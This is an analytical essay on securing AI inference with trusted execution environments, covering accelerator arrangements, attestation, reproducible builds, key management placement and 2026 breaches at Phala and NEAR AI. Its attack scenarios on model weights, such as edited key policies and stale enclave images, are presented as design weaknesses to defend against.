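The prototype in *OpenPcc* shows what the end-to-end path costs in practice. A fresh attestation took about 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 from a cold start, because it involves online services at both Intel and Nvidia. The user's software then needed only 1.5 milliseconds to check the result. The prototype avoids the long wait on most requests by using one attestation document for several minutes. If *n* requests share a document, the average cost per request is

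2,032 ms ÷ *n* + 1.53 ms

which comes to about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests. Encrypting and decrypting the prompt took microseconds. Over all the tested combinations of prompt length and load, the median delay before the first token was 6.7% longer than on the same service without protection. The increase reached 28.9% for a single short prompt and fell below 1% for the heaviest load, where the GPU's own work takes up nearly all the time. These are results for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

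Before an answer leaves the machine, the *OpenPcc* prototype also deletes the prompt, the keys for that request and its entries in the KV cache, a step that the white paper lacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count cached prompts and documents from storage among the data to protect, but their sequence doesn't cover where such data stay between requests or when the enclave deletes them. Deleting everything is the safest choice, but it means that in a long conversation the model has to process all the earlier messages again at every turn.

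*OpenPcc* grades several published designs on seven properties, using only public material. It gives the white paper half marks for deleting user data and for end-to-end encryption. The encryption grade is reasonable, since the white paper presents that feature as one of two options. The table gives the white paper no marks for remote attestation, which is hard to understand because the KMS won't release the data key without an attestation document. The text of *OpenPcc* contradicts its table and counts Anthropic's design among those that provide attestation.

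### Four ways to include an accelerator

The confidential boundary also has to include the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four ways to do this and don't recommend one over the others.

| Arrangement | Where weights and prompts are readable | What crosses the link to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on the accelerator alone | Accelerator | Ciphertext |
| Paired TEEs on CPU and accelerator | CPU enclave and accelerator | Ciphertext |
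| Hardware rules that let only the CPU enclave reach the accelerator | CPU enclave, link and accelerator | Readable data |
| Whole virtual machine as the TEE | Virtual machine, link and accelerator | Readable data |

**A TEE on the accelerator alone** leaves the fewest places to attack. The accelerator either generates the decryption key and never releases it, or obtains the key from a KMS that has checked the accelerator's attestation document. Programs on the main processor forward ciphertext that they can't read, so they don't need an enclave.

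A working prototype existed three years before the white paper. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes experimental security hardware added to the IPU, an AI chip made by Graphcore. A separate security chip on the board gives each device a unique identity, and encryption engines on the IPU run at the full speed of the connection to the host. Confidential mode slowed the training of standard neural networks by less than 5%, and the system ran up to 17 times faster than one that relied on AMD's CPU enclaves.

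The IPU suits this arrangement because its compiler decides every calculation and every movement of data in advance. The host can deliver the compiled program encrypted and then has little control over how it runs. Vaswani and colleagues point out that with a GPU, the owner has to trust the driver on the host to some extent. Large language models would add another difficulty, because any part of the inference server that needs to read prompts would have to move from the main processor to the accelerator.

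The prototype was also far from able to serve a frontier model. Each chip had about 900 megabytes of memory of its own, so a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill more than 2,000 chips. The links between chips were unencrypted and therefore open to physical attack, though Vaswani and colleagues expected that a later generation could fix this. They tested only training, and wrote that the system needed significant work before it would be ready for production.

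Nvidia's H100 needs **paired TEEs**, in which a CPU enclave decrypts everything and encrypts it again for the GPU. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the two devices agree on a key for the link through a standard protocol called SPDM, then encrypt the traffic with AES-256-GCM, which also reveals tampering. This arrangement works with GPUs that are already on the market, but the owner has to trust a second enclave and all the software in it.

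Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite as an example a Stanford prototype described in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The prototype combines an H100 with an AMD confidential virtual machine. The user's software agrees on a secret with the enclave on the CPU, so the encrypted channel from the user ends there and the GPU never shares a key with the user. Besides switching on the chips' confidential modes, Hazy Research had to build its own protocol to protect the route from the user's machine to the enclave, because it found no ready-made code for this.

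The user needs evidence about both the CPU enclave and the accelerator, because a genuine enclave could pass prompts to an accelerator that has its debugging tools switched on. In *OpenPcc*, the enclave collects a report from each device and sends both to Intel's attestation service, which returns one signed document covering both. The user's software continues only if the document shows that the GPU started with verified firmware and that its debugging interface is off. Cohere uses the same Intel service for its commercial product.

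**Hardware rules that reserve the accelerator for the CPU enclave** are meant for accelerators that lack their own confidential mode. Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses, had no such mode in October 2025, according to elsiejang1.

Under these rules, the machine can allow only the enclave's processor cores to run code that accesses the accelerator. It can also set up one-way memory, where the enclave writes inputs to an area that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes results to an area that only the enclave can read. Other software on the host then cannot reach the data, although the data cross the link unencrypted.

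Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this is "not airtight" and may be open to some attacks, including certain side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing. They add that if the accelerator has no confidential mode, a secure system would also need memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and a way to disable its debugging tools.

The argument for leaving traffic to an accelerator unencrypted is speed. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2023) objected in *ACAI* that encryption requires extra copying and extra work at both ends, which defeats the purpose of having a fast chip. Their system, developed at ETH Zurich, lets a confidential virtual machine on Arm processors use an accelerator directly and relies on the processor's memory protection instead of encryption. They built it without changing the hardware or software of either device.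 Their objection is weaker now that well-tuned services on Nvidia's Blackwell chips lose only a few per cent in performance.

Newer connections can encrypt the traffic between processor and device in hardware. *Ascend-CC* (2024) mentions a standard for this called IDE, introduced with the fifth generation of PCIe, which also protects the traffic from alteration. An accelerator that supported both IDE and TDISP would no longer need the special access rules, because it could be one of a pair of TEEs.

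**Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE** looks like the simplest solution. The accelerator belongs to the virtual machine, so it is "by definition, inside the confidential boundary", as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it. The drawback is that a confidential virtual machine has a larger trusted computing base. The two companies' warning about unencrypted delivery also applies here, since this arrangement does not use encryption on the accelerator.

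On Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, however, an ordinary accelerator can exchange data only through memory that the host can read. The arrangement therefore needs a platform that keeps the operator out of the virtual machine and the accelerator by other means. Amazon says it designed its Nitro System to give its own operators no access, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified this.

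The name can also cause confusion with systems like the H100's, which use a confidential virtual machine too. Such systems count as paired TEEs because the H100 has its own TEE and receives encrypted data. Nvidia puts the whole inference server inside the virtual machine, along with anything else that can read weights, prompts, the KV cache or request details.

All four arrangements involve one processor and one accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that real systems often spread a model over many accelerators, but they leave the security of the connections between accelerators out of scope. A frontier developer would have to add protection for those connections, such as the encrypted NVLink in Nvidia's newer chips.

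### Encryption to particular GPUs

OpenAI asked in 2024 for weights encrypted for particular GPUs, and only a TEE confined to the accelerator can fully meet that request. If each chip generates its own key pair and keeps the private key, the weights' owner can encrypt them for exactly the chips it chooses. Envelope encryption makes this practical for a large fleet, because the owner encrypts the two terabytes of weights once with a data key, then encrypts only that small key separately for each chip.

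If a KMS supplies the key instead, it has to check the individual chip's identity, so OpenAI's requirement becomes a rule that someone could later change.

Paired TEEs meet the requirement only for the final transfer, from the CPU enclave to the GPU. The two arrangements that send unencrypted data to the accelerator don't meet it at all, because the accelerator has no key to which data could be encrypted.

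## How small can the code inside the enclave be, and who can check it?

Encrypting weights for a specific GPU protects them only if the software on that machine doesn't let them leave. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so someone has to examine the program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the model loader must do only what inference strictly requires with weights and prompts. Common engineering practices break this rule, such as logging requests to find bugs, saving error reports with the text that caused the error, and keeping a way to log in and inspect the system. These practices are sensible on a normal server, but in an enclave each one can leak data.

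### Leaving out what inference doesn't need

A small program is easier to examine and has fewer places for bugs. Developers usually package cloud software on top of a ready-made base image, which already contains a shell, system tools and libraries. A model loader never uses most of these, but an intruder might. The white paper recommends starting from an empty base image instead. The developer adds only the libraries the loader needs, removes unnecessary dependencies, and audits the rest. The audit matters because an attacker can tamper with a library at its source, before the developer downloads it.

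Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn against unnecessary open ports, the numbered addresses at which a program accepts messages. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a configuration file lists the outside services that the enclave may contact through its one channel to the host. The list can allow too many services from the start, or keep entries that a new version of the program no longer needs. The list helps contain an enclave program that has gone wrong, but a dishonest operator who controls the host can edit the list.

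Even a single channel carries model files, prompts and replies from the KMS, and a bug in the code that interprets any of them could let an attacker run a program inside the enclave. According to the white paper, RAND's two highest security levels require the developer to specify the enclave's code in advance, have it audited and sign it.

### Checking the source, then the binary

Auditors need access to the source code, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to provide it. In the shared-source model, the model owner and the service provider own the code together. The model owner checks that the code can't leak the weights, and the service provider checks that it can't leak customers' data. Users have to rely on those two companies. In the open-source model, anyone can read the code, so users can check how it handles their prompts or pay someone to do it.

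Publishing the code needn't expose the model, because the loader contains no secrets. A frontier developer might still object, since the software that makes its service fast and cheap is valuable too.

Auditors read source code, but the machine runs a compiled binary, and the two may not match. If the model owner compiles the program, the provider and the users can't be sure that the owner hasn't added a function that reveals prompts. If the provider compiles it, the owner can't be sure that the provider hasn't added one that reveals the weights.

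The white paper gives three routes to what it calls binary assurance. The strongest is a reproducible build, which produces identical output for everyone who runs it. One party publishes the binary, and the others build their own copies and compare them with it. Every stage has to be reproducible: compiling the program, assembling the container image (the program packed with its libraries), and packaging that as an enclave image. Bazel, an open-source build tool from Google, can produce such builds for Google's Confidential Space.

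Without a reproducible build, an analyst can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the binary with the source. This takes more judgement than checking a reproducible build, because compilers rearrange code heavily and the analyst has to explain each difference. A deliberate flaw of a few instructions could pass for an innocent difference.

The remaining option is to use a program that an outside organisation or open-source project has already built and vouched for. That organisation or project still needs its own evidence, from a reproducible build or a binary analysis, because otherwise the parties have only shifted their trust to it.

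### Two builds of the same program

Suppose a model owner and a cloud provider have both audited version 12 of a model loader and want to approve its measurement in the KMS.

1. Each company downloads the same source code and the same versions of the compiler and libraries.
2. The owner builds an image, and its measurement begins with 7c1e.
3. The provider builds the image separately and also gets 7c1e.
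4. The companies enter 7c1e in the KMS policy.

Now suppose an intruder controls the owner's build machine and adds a few lines that send decrypted weights through the channel to the host. The source code remains clean, so another audit of it would find nothing, but the owner's image now has the measurement b904. If the owner were working alone, it would enter b904 in the policy, and every later attestation would succeed because the enclave would be running exactly the program the owner had approved. But the provider's result is 7c1e, and the mismatch reveals the problem before anyone approves the image.

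The measurement is *m* = *H*(*B*(*s*, *t*)), where *s* is the source, *t* the build tools, *B* the build process and *H* the hash function. Two honest builders get the same *m* only if *B* always gives the same output for the same *s* and *t*. Ordinary build processes often don't, because they may write the current time into a file or store files in whatever order the disk returns them. Even a different timestamp changes the hash, so comparing hashes can't distinguish an honest build from a tampered one.

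Matching hashes don't rule out a problem that both builders share. If both download the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same corrupted image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk whose speakers showed that a vendor's website delivered enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. A second build also can't detect malicious code that an intruder has added to the source from a developer's hacked laptop, and only someone reading the source could find it.

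### What serving a large model brings in

Code that serves a large language model is hard to keep tiny and fully audited. The inference machine in the *OpenPcc* prototype runs Debian Linux, Nvidia's GPU driver and CUDA libraries, the serving engine vLLM, and attestation software from both Intel and Nvidia. Engines like vLLM also depend on PyTorch, a large neural-network library. The white paper lists the Linux kernel and PyTorch among the components whose flaws endanger the enclave, but it doesn't explain how to serve a frontier model without them.

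This software also changes often. Each update produces a new measurement, and an audit of the old version gives little assurance about the new one. Updating slowly leaves known bugs in place, but a provider that updates quickly may be running code that no outsider has had time to read.

Reproducible builds are also harder at this scale. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google uses proprietary tools to build its own version of the firmware that starts confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud, and that requests for a reproducible build were unsuccessful. A customer could make everything above the firmware reproducible and still be unable to rebuild the first program that runs. According to *OpenPcc*, tools exist for each layer, but nobody has yet combined them into one reproducible build of a whole confidential virtual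 machine at production scale.

Even a complete set of reproducible binaries doesn't determine how the machine will behave, because configuration data can change what a program does. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The firm explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting in those files to make the enclave load extra code, such as a program that records every message, and the attestation would still have been valid.

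Trail of Bits found a similar gap in the tables an operating system uses to identify its hardware. A hostile hypervisor could have listed fake devices there to gain access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the hardware tables at start-up. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four, and it gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. The auditors advise measuring every input or treating it as hostile, and testing what happens when components misbehave. They also found that full reproducibility remained difficult despite Meta's progress.

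### A small guard around untrusted AI code

If nobody can properly audit the serving software, a developer can try to make security depend less on how that software behaves. Edgeless Systems, a German security company, took this approach in its product Continuum. NVIDIA, which worked with the company, says a thorough review of AI code is impractical because the code is complex and changes regularly. Edgeless therefore designed Continuum on the assumption that the AI code might leak prompts, by accident or on purpose.

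The AI code runs in a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine with an H100. The sandbox is an adapted version of gVisor, software from Google that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles them itself. It also blocks network traffic. A request takes this path:

1. The user's software verifies the deployment through an attestation service, which runs in a confidential virtual machine of its own, and encrypts the prompt.
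2. A small encryption proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the prompt and passes it in.
3. The AI code runs the model on the GPU and gives its answer to the proxy.
4. The proxy encrypts the answer and sends it to the user.

Auditors can then focus on the sandbox, the proxy, the attestation service and a minimal operating system that nobody can alter while it runs. The serving engine can change every week without a new audit each time. The design would also help a developer that wants to ship secret accelerator code inside the encrypted model files, where outside reviewers can't read it.

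NVIDIA's claim that the AI code "has no means to leak prompts and responses in plaintext" is too strong. The sandbox blocks access to disk and network, but the code still reads many users' prompts and writes their answers. A malicious version could copy one customer's prompt into another customer's answer, and the proxy would encrypt and deliver it as usual. A separate copy of the engine for each user would prevent this, but the provider would lose the savings from processing many requests together. The sandbox also has to let the AI code use the GPU, so the interface to the driver remains a possible way out. These remaining routes are narrower and take more skill to use than disk or network access.

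### Two failures in November 2026

In November 2026 two companies that sell inference inside TEEs, Phala and NEAR AI, suffered breaches with quite different causes.

Phala's breach came to light through research at the security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the researchers put fake credentials into about two million prompts to AI services and watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been stealing data from three inference providers for months, and that none of them knew until the researchers told them. Some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-data-retention flag, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them.

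OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). It had not named the three providers by 1 December (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them (*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, 2026).

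Phala uses TEEs for all its private inference, and Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. But the breached server was running in a development bypass mode, which programmers use for testing. The attackers also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

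A smaller enclave program would not have helped here, because the protection was not in force. A check by the sender might have helped, since attestation should reveal a server in bypass mode, but only to someone who examines the document before sending a prompt. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and the people who wrote those prompts were poorly placed to check the server because they reached it through a gateway.

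NEAR AI's hardware protection worked, but the software inside it had a flaw. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that an attacker exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the serving engine, to run code on one inference server. On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also reached other systems from that server and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attack also exposed the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents, but those agents ran on an older system outside the TEE.

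Miller traces the breach to two mistakes. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights. Operators are meant to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. A bug in NEAR AI's own proxy then let a request from outside reach an administrative function.

This is a good argument for the white paper's rule. A service that loads a fixed model and answers prompts doesn't need to accept new weights while it runs, so a program with only the code inference requires would not have contained the function. A sandbox without network access might also have kept the attacker from reaching other systems, but it would not have hidden the prompts from code running in the engine, since the engine has to read them.

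NEAR AI already published its code, dependencies and configuration, and after the incident it promised to analyse the inference software as rigorously as the enclave.

### What outside reviewers caught

Because NEAR AI's configuration was public, outsiders had a chance to find the weakness first, and a company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, came close. It had reviewed every image since July. Miller reports that teemoon noted the missing password in its August reviews. In September it noted that only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside access to the administrative functions. It missed the bug in the proxy and the fact that one of the functions could run an attacker's code. The password was still missing in November, so teemoon's finding had not led to a fix.

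Miller describes another flaw that reviewers missed, this one at Venice, a service that resells encrypted inference from NEAR AI and Phala. The key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so an insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March, including one review by Miller, without noticing the flaw. A researcher known as KTibow later reported it.

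These volunteers had the source code and the attestation evidence, which is all the white paper's open-source arrangement offers. They lacked time and money, and nobody was obliged to answer them. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of one shared component, and found no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covers such software. Meta's system, by contrast, had a professional audit before launch, with a written response to each finding. The audit and responses seem to have mattered more than openness alone, although one audit and three volunteer cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

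### OpenPcc's open alternative

The June 2026 paper *OpenPcc* criticises the large developers for giving outsiders too little to check. It objects that Google's Private AI Compute is closed source, with no binary available to inspect, and that Anthropic's white paper comes without an implementation that others could deploy. None of the six designs in the paper's comparison lets an outsider rebuild the complete running system from source and confirm its measurement.

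The paper offers an open-source prototype that runs on hardware anyone can buy, Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia's H100. Intel and Nvidia, not the company running the service, vouch for the machine. The inference image it describes has no remote login, shell, privileged account or package manager, and it has a single port for inference and attestation. A separate gateway directs requests and stores attestation documents, but it holds no keys and receives only encrypted prompts. Users don't need to trust the gateway with their data, so its code can stay outside the enclave.

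The *OpenPcc* prototype doesn't yet meet the paper's own standard for openness. The comparison table gives *OpenPcc* full marks for reproducible builds, but its future work section says the prototype starts from a Debian image and has no reproducible build. The prototype also lacks the public log in which the operator would list every measurement it has used. It should have received partial credit at most under the standard applied to the other designs in the table.

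The checks in the user's client software also look lenient. The client accepts a processor whose security status is "out of date", and the paper's description of the implementation names only one CPU measurement, that of the firmware. On Intel's TDX, the kernel and the applications normally have their own measurements. If the client checks only the firmware measurement, a provider could replace the serving program with one that logs prompts and still pass the check, although the paper's security analysis assumes that the client would catch this.

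The signed document in *OpenPcc* covers only one CPU enclave and one H100. The paper does not specify what a user should check when a frontier model runs across several machines.

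## Who holds the keys that decrypt the weights?

Auditing the model loader and reproducing its build do little to protect the weights if someone can get the decryption key without using the loader. An intruder may be able to copy the encrypted files from cloud storage, and with the key could decrypt the model on any computer.

A good key management system (KMS) never reveals its own keys and offers only a few fixed operations, such as "decrypt". Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a KMS, a thief no longer has to know the key and only needs permission under the KMS's policy. The weights are therefore only as safe as the machine that holds the key and the accounts that can change the policy.

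### Releasing a key to an enclave

In the envelope encryption described earlier, a data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key (KEK) in the KMS encrypts, or "wraps", the DEK. To replace the KEK, the owner can rewrap the DEK, which is 32 bytes for a 256-bit key, without re-encrypting the two terabytes of weights. The owner can also wrap one DEK under several KEKs, for example one per cloud company, and later revoke one company's access without affecting the others.

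The enclave gets the data encryption key (DEK) through attestation-gated key release. It sends the key management service (KMS) an attestation document with a fresh public key, followed by the wrapped DEK. If the document satisfies the policy, the KMS returns the DEK encrypted with that public key.

The host loader relays these messages, so a malicious loader could replay an old attestation document. The KMS would then encrypt the DEK for an enclave that may no longer exist, and the host couldn't decrypt the reply. But the replay could still give the KMS outdated information about the machine's state, for example if the document dates from before someone discovered a flaw in the firmware. Some newer designs prevent this by having the KMS issue a single-use random number that the enclave must include in the document.

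A dishonest host could also pose as the KMS. The enclave's public key isn't secret, so the host could generate its own DEK, encrypt a different model with it, and send both to the enclave. The real weights would stay safe, but users would get answers from the substituted model. The model loader therefore has to verify the KMS's identity as carefully as the KMS verifies the enclave's.

The check also depends on what the measurement covers. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from c8s, the company's version of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. In c8s, one confidential virtual machine usually runs many programs, and the hardware measures the machine at launch, before anyone knows which programs it will run. Two programs on that machine would present the same attestation, so a KMS that checked only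 the launch measurement would give either one the other's keys.

*C8s* (2026) describes a key broker that authorises the release of a key only after checking the virtual machine's measurement and firmware version, the hash of the individual program, and a rule for that key.

### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places where the KMS could run.

| Location of the KMS | Who could decrypt the weights | Hard to build | After a restart of the KMS |
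|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's service | The provider, and anyone who can edit the key policy | Little beyond a correct policy | The provider's service restores the key |
| Model owner's machine | The owner, and an intruder who controls that machine | Secure key storage, attestation checks, a protected connection | The owner restores the key from its own storage |
| Inside the enclave | Nobody outside it, if the hardware and code are sound | The same KMS, plus a way to preserve the key | The key is gone unless another enclave has a copy |

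An inference server that restarts is a simpler case if the KMS runs elsewhere. The server attests again and receives the DEK again.

**The cloud provider's service** is the most convenient choice, because the provider has already built it and it may be able to check enclaves' attestation documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use an Amazon example to show the weakness. Suppose an attacker takes over the administrator account that a model owner has with AWS, Amazon's cloud service:

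1. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the KMS key that protects them.
2. The attacker edits the key's policy to give their own account permission to decrypt.
3. The KMS follows the new policy and unwraps the DEK.
4. The attacker decrypts the weights on a machine of their choice.

An attacker who can rewrite the key-release policy can get the keys without breaking any encryption or touching the enclave, which continues to pass attestation. This is true even if the original policy allowed only one measurement.

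Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore decrypt the weights, and so can anyone who can grant themselves permission to edit it. An owner counting the people who can read the weights has to include both groups. An attacker may only need to phish or bribe one of these people, or use one of their leaked access tokens.

The cloud company could also bypass the policy altogether, because it runs the KMS and often stores the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this arrangement breaks the assurance that the provider can't read the model. They raise the same objection to any KMS that another party controls and only software rules protect. A cloud KMS still helps against weaker attackers, such as someone who copies the storage bucket or breaks into one inference server, but it doesn't make the model fully confidential because the owner still has to trust the provider.

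**If the model owner runs the KMS on its own machine**, the cloud company doesn't hold the key. But the owner then has to build a KMS that protects its keys and verifies attestation documents correctly, both of which are difficult. If the KMS checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker can start a malicious enclave and receive the DEK. The connection between the enclave and the KMS may also have to cross the internet.

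Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That is true if the attacker has taken over the owner's cloud account, but an intruder on the owner's own KMS machine, or a staff member with enough access, could still edit the policy or take the key. The option therefore suits a developer that sends its model to someone else's cloud or to a customer's premises, but it does much less to protect the weights from the developer's own employees.

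*C8s* describes a system that lets an owner keep control of the key while someone else runs the rest. In its recommended mode, the owner runs a small service that holds the key. The broker forwards the enclave's attestation document to this service, which checks the document independently and encrypts the key for that enclave. The broker handles the key only in encrypted form, and the owner can refuse any request.

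Many cloud KMS products can't encrypt a key for an arbitrary outside public key, according to *C8s*, so the system has a fallback in which the broker fetches the unencrypted key and passes it on. An attacker who compromised the broker could read every key that passed through it until someone noticed.

A KMS on the owner's premises also has to be about as reliable as the inference service. If the KMS goes down, servers that have already loaded the model keep working, but no new server can start, so the service could run short of capacity if demand surges during the outage.

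A KMS inside the enclave generates the key there and never exports it. Neither the cloud company nor the owner's staff can read the key, and key requests no longer have to leave the enclave.

### What RAND's levels require

RAND's five security levels set stricter requirements for keys as they rise. Level 1 calls for encrypted weights. Level 2 adds 256-bit encryption and requires the organisation to keep all its keys in a key management system (KMS). At level 3, the organisation can't share the devices that hold the keys with other organisations, which seems to exclude a standard cloud KMS that serves many customers from the same hardware.

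Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND as requiring keys to be isolated in a trusted execution environment at security levels 4 and 5, "effectively requiring" that the KMS run inside the enclave. Their reading deserves some weight because Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), co-wrote RAND's report.

Still, they cite a requirement that the key be generated and stored within a TEE, which a KMS in a separate enclave would arguably also meet. Separation could also limit the damage from a break-in. The inference enclave contains a large serving engine, and an intruder who exploits a bug there, as happened at NEAR AI, can probably read the loaded model. If the KMS ran in the same enclave, the intruder might also get a KEK that protects other models.

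### When an enclave loses its memory

A restart wipes an enclave's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some current enclaves based on virtual machines have neither persistent storage nor a secret source of randomness that could regenerate the same key after a restart. A key management service (KMS) could run in an enclave that never shuts down and keep the key in encrypted memory, but they warn that this complicates the engineering.

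A power cut would then destroy the KEK and make every file it protects unreadable. An owner with an unencrypted copy of the weights could encrypt them again under a new key. For the most dangerous models, however, the white paper suggests destroying that copy after provisioning, or never letting one exist outside an enclave. An owner who did either could lose the model in a power cut.

*C8s* reduces this risk by running several copies of its key broker. The first copy generates a signing key. Each new copy proves that it has the same measurement, and an existing copy then encrypts the signing key for it. If all the copies fail at once, the signing key is lost, and the operator has to verify a new broker by hand. The system can recover because the key only signs certificates and other messages, and a new key can do the same. A KEK for weights is irreplaceable, so its owner would want copies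 in several data centres.

An existing broker accepts a new one only if their measurements match, so an updated version couldn't get the key this way. A KMS meant to last for years therefore needs a rule for passing the key to its successor. Whoever controls that rule could name a program that leaks the key, which is similar to the problem with the AWS administrator.

In *C8s*, the operator signs the list of approved programs. The broker shows the list it currently enforces and the previous one to anyone who asks, so a verifier can notice a recent change. A complete public history is future work.

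### Logs, disconnection and retired enclaves

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners to log every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. The log should be fairly easy to read, because an enclave needs the DEK only when it loads the model. A key release that doesn't match a server start deserves investigation. The people whose actions the log records must not be able to tamper with it. From level 2, RAND requires organisations to record sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but no edits.

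For especially risky models, the owner can keep the KMS offline and connect it only while a server loads the weights. An attacker who has stolen valid credentials then has much less time to use them. But a server that crashes at night can't reload the weights until someone, or an automatic process, reconnects the KMS, and an attacker may try to trigger an automatic process. Disconnection also works poorly for a KMS inside the inference enclave, because the enclave has to stay in contact with the host to serve users.

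Retiring an enclave program requires care as well. Suppose version 12 of a model loader has a bug that lets an attacker run code inside the enclave. The owner releases version 13 and adds its measurement to the policy, but forgets to remove version 12. An attacker who controls a host can then:

1. start the old image, which isn't secret,
2. pass attestation, since the image is genuine and still approved,
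3. receive the DEK and load the weights,
4. use the bug to copy the weights out.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The defence is to remove the old measurement from the policy, which is simple for one server but harder for a large fleet. Once the owner removes version 12's measurement, servers still running that version can't reload the model after a crash. But the attack remains possible while the owner waits for every server to be updated.

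Removing a measurement also doesn't affect an enclave that already has the key. *C8s* handles programs that are already running by giving them short-lived certificates. To renew its certificate, a program has to attest again, and the broker rejects the renewal if the measurement is no longer approved or the firmware is too old. The program loses contact with the rest of the system when its certificate expires, but this doesn't by itself erase a key from the program's memory.

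### How much one key can encrypt

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed the limits of a cipher. One such limit applies to AES-GCM, a widely used method that encrypts data and reveals tampering. A trillion parameters at two bytes each make 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the standard from the US agency NIST, allows at most 2<sup>39</sup> − 256 bits in one message:

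(2<sup>39</sup> − 256) ÷ 8 = 68,719,476,704 bytes

That is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. Dividing the file by the limit gives

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 68,719,476,704 ≈ 29.1

so the owner has to encrypt the weights in at least 30 separate parts. The limit comes from a 32-bit counter. AES-GCM turns each value of the counter into 16 bytes of apparent noise, which it combines with 16 bytes of data, and after about four billion blocks the counter would start to repeat.

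Each part also needs its own initialisation vector (IV), a number that must not repeat under the same key. If an IV repeats, two parts get the same noise, and an attacker can cancel it out by combining the two ciphertexts. The attacker can probably also learn enough to forge data that passes the tampering check. Dworkin considers unique IVs almost as important as keeping the key secret.

With random IVs, the standard allows at most 2<sup>32</sup> messages per key, about 4.3 billion. Encrypting a model in thirty parts uses almost none of that allowance, but an owner may prefer smaller pieces that a server can load separately. At 4 KiB per piece, the same model has about 488 million pieces, and encrypting it a ninth time with the same key would exceed the limit. The warning from Pattern Labs and Anthropic matters most for an owner who uses small pieces and encrypts many models or versions under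 one key.

Numbering the pieces instead of using random IVs can avoid this limit, but it is unsafe if the owner encrypts a new version of the model under the same key and starts again from one, because every IV then repeats. Using a fresh DEK for each version solves both problems, and with envelope encryption it requires only one more wrapped key.

Splitting the file also lets a dishonest host reorder the parts or mix in some from an older version, and each part would still pass its own check. The owner can prevent this by including the version and part number in the data that AES-GCM authenticates without encrypting.

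These limits may loosen. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) asked for views on variants of AES-GCM that would allow many more messages per key, after participants at two workshops called the current limit a significant problem. It also mentioned a different kind of encryption that would probably allow longer messages.

### Stolen now, decrypted later

Someone who copies the encrypted weights today can keep them until a way to decrypt them becomes available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a later breach of the KMS, a mathematical breakthrough and quantum computers among the possibilities. Replacing the KEK doesn't help if the thief eventually obtains the old one, because the old KEK can still decrypt the stolen wrapped DEK. Encrypting the weights again under a new DEK protects only the new copy.

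An owner who retires a model can destroy its KEK and every copy of the DEK. Nobody can then steal the keys from the KMS, but someone could still break the encryption itself in the future. Key delivery may be the weaker point, because quantum computers threaten common public-key methods more than AES. The host carries the message in which the KMS sends the DEK to the enclave. A host that records this message today might be able to decrypt it one day, unless the KMS uses a quantum-resistant method. Storage controls therefore remain important even though the files are encrypted.

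### Who would authorise the GPUs?

In a 2024 post, OpenAI proposed encrypting weights for identified GPUs, so that only those "belonging to authorized parties" could decrypt them, but didn't specify who would authorise those parties.

The model's developer is the obvious candidate to hold the keys. It could wrap the DEK for each chosen chip and keep the DEK offline. An attacker who took over the developer's cloud account could then edit any policy there but still couldn't add a GPU to the chosen set, because that requires the DEK. This is an advantage over the cloud KMS in the AWS example.

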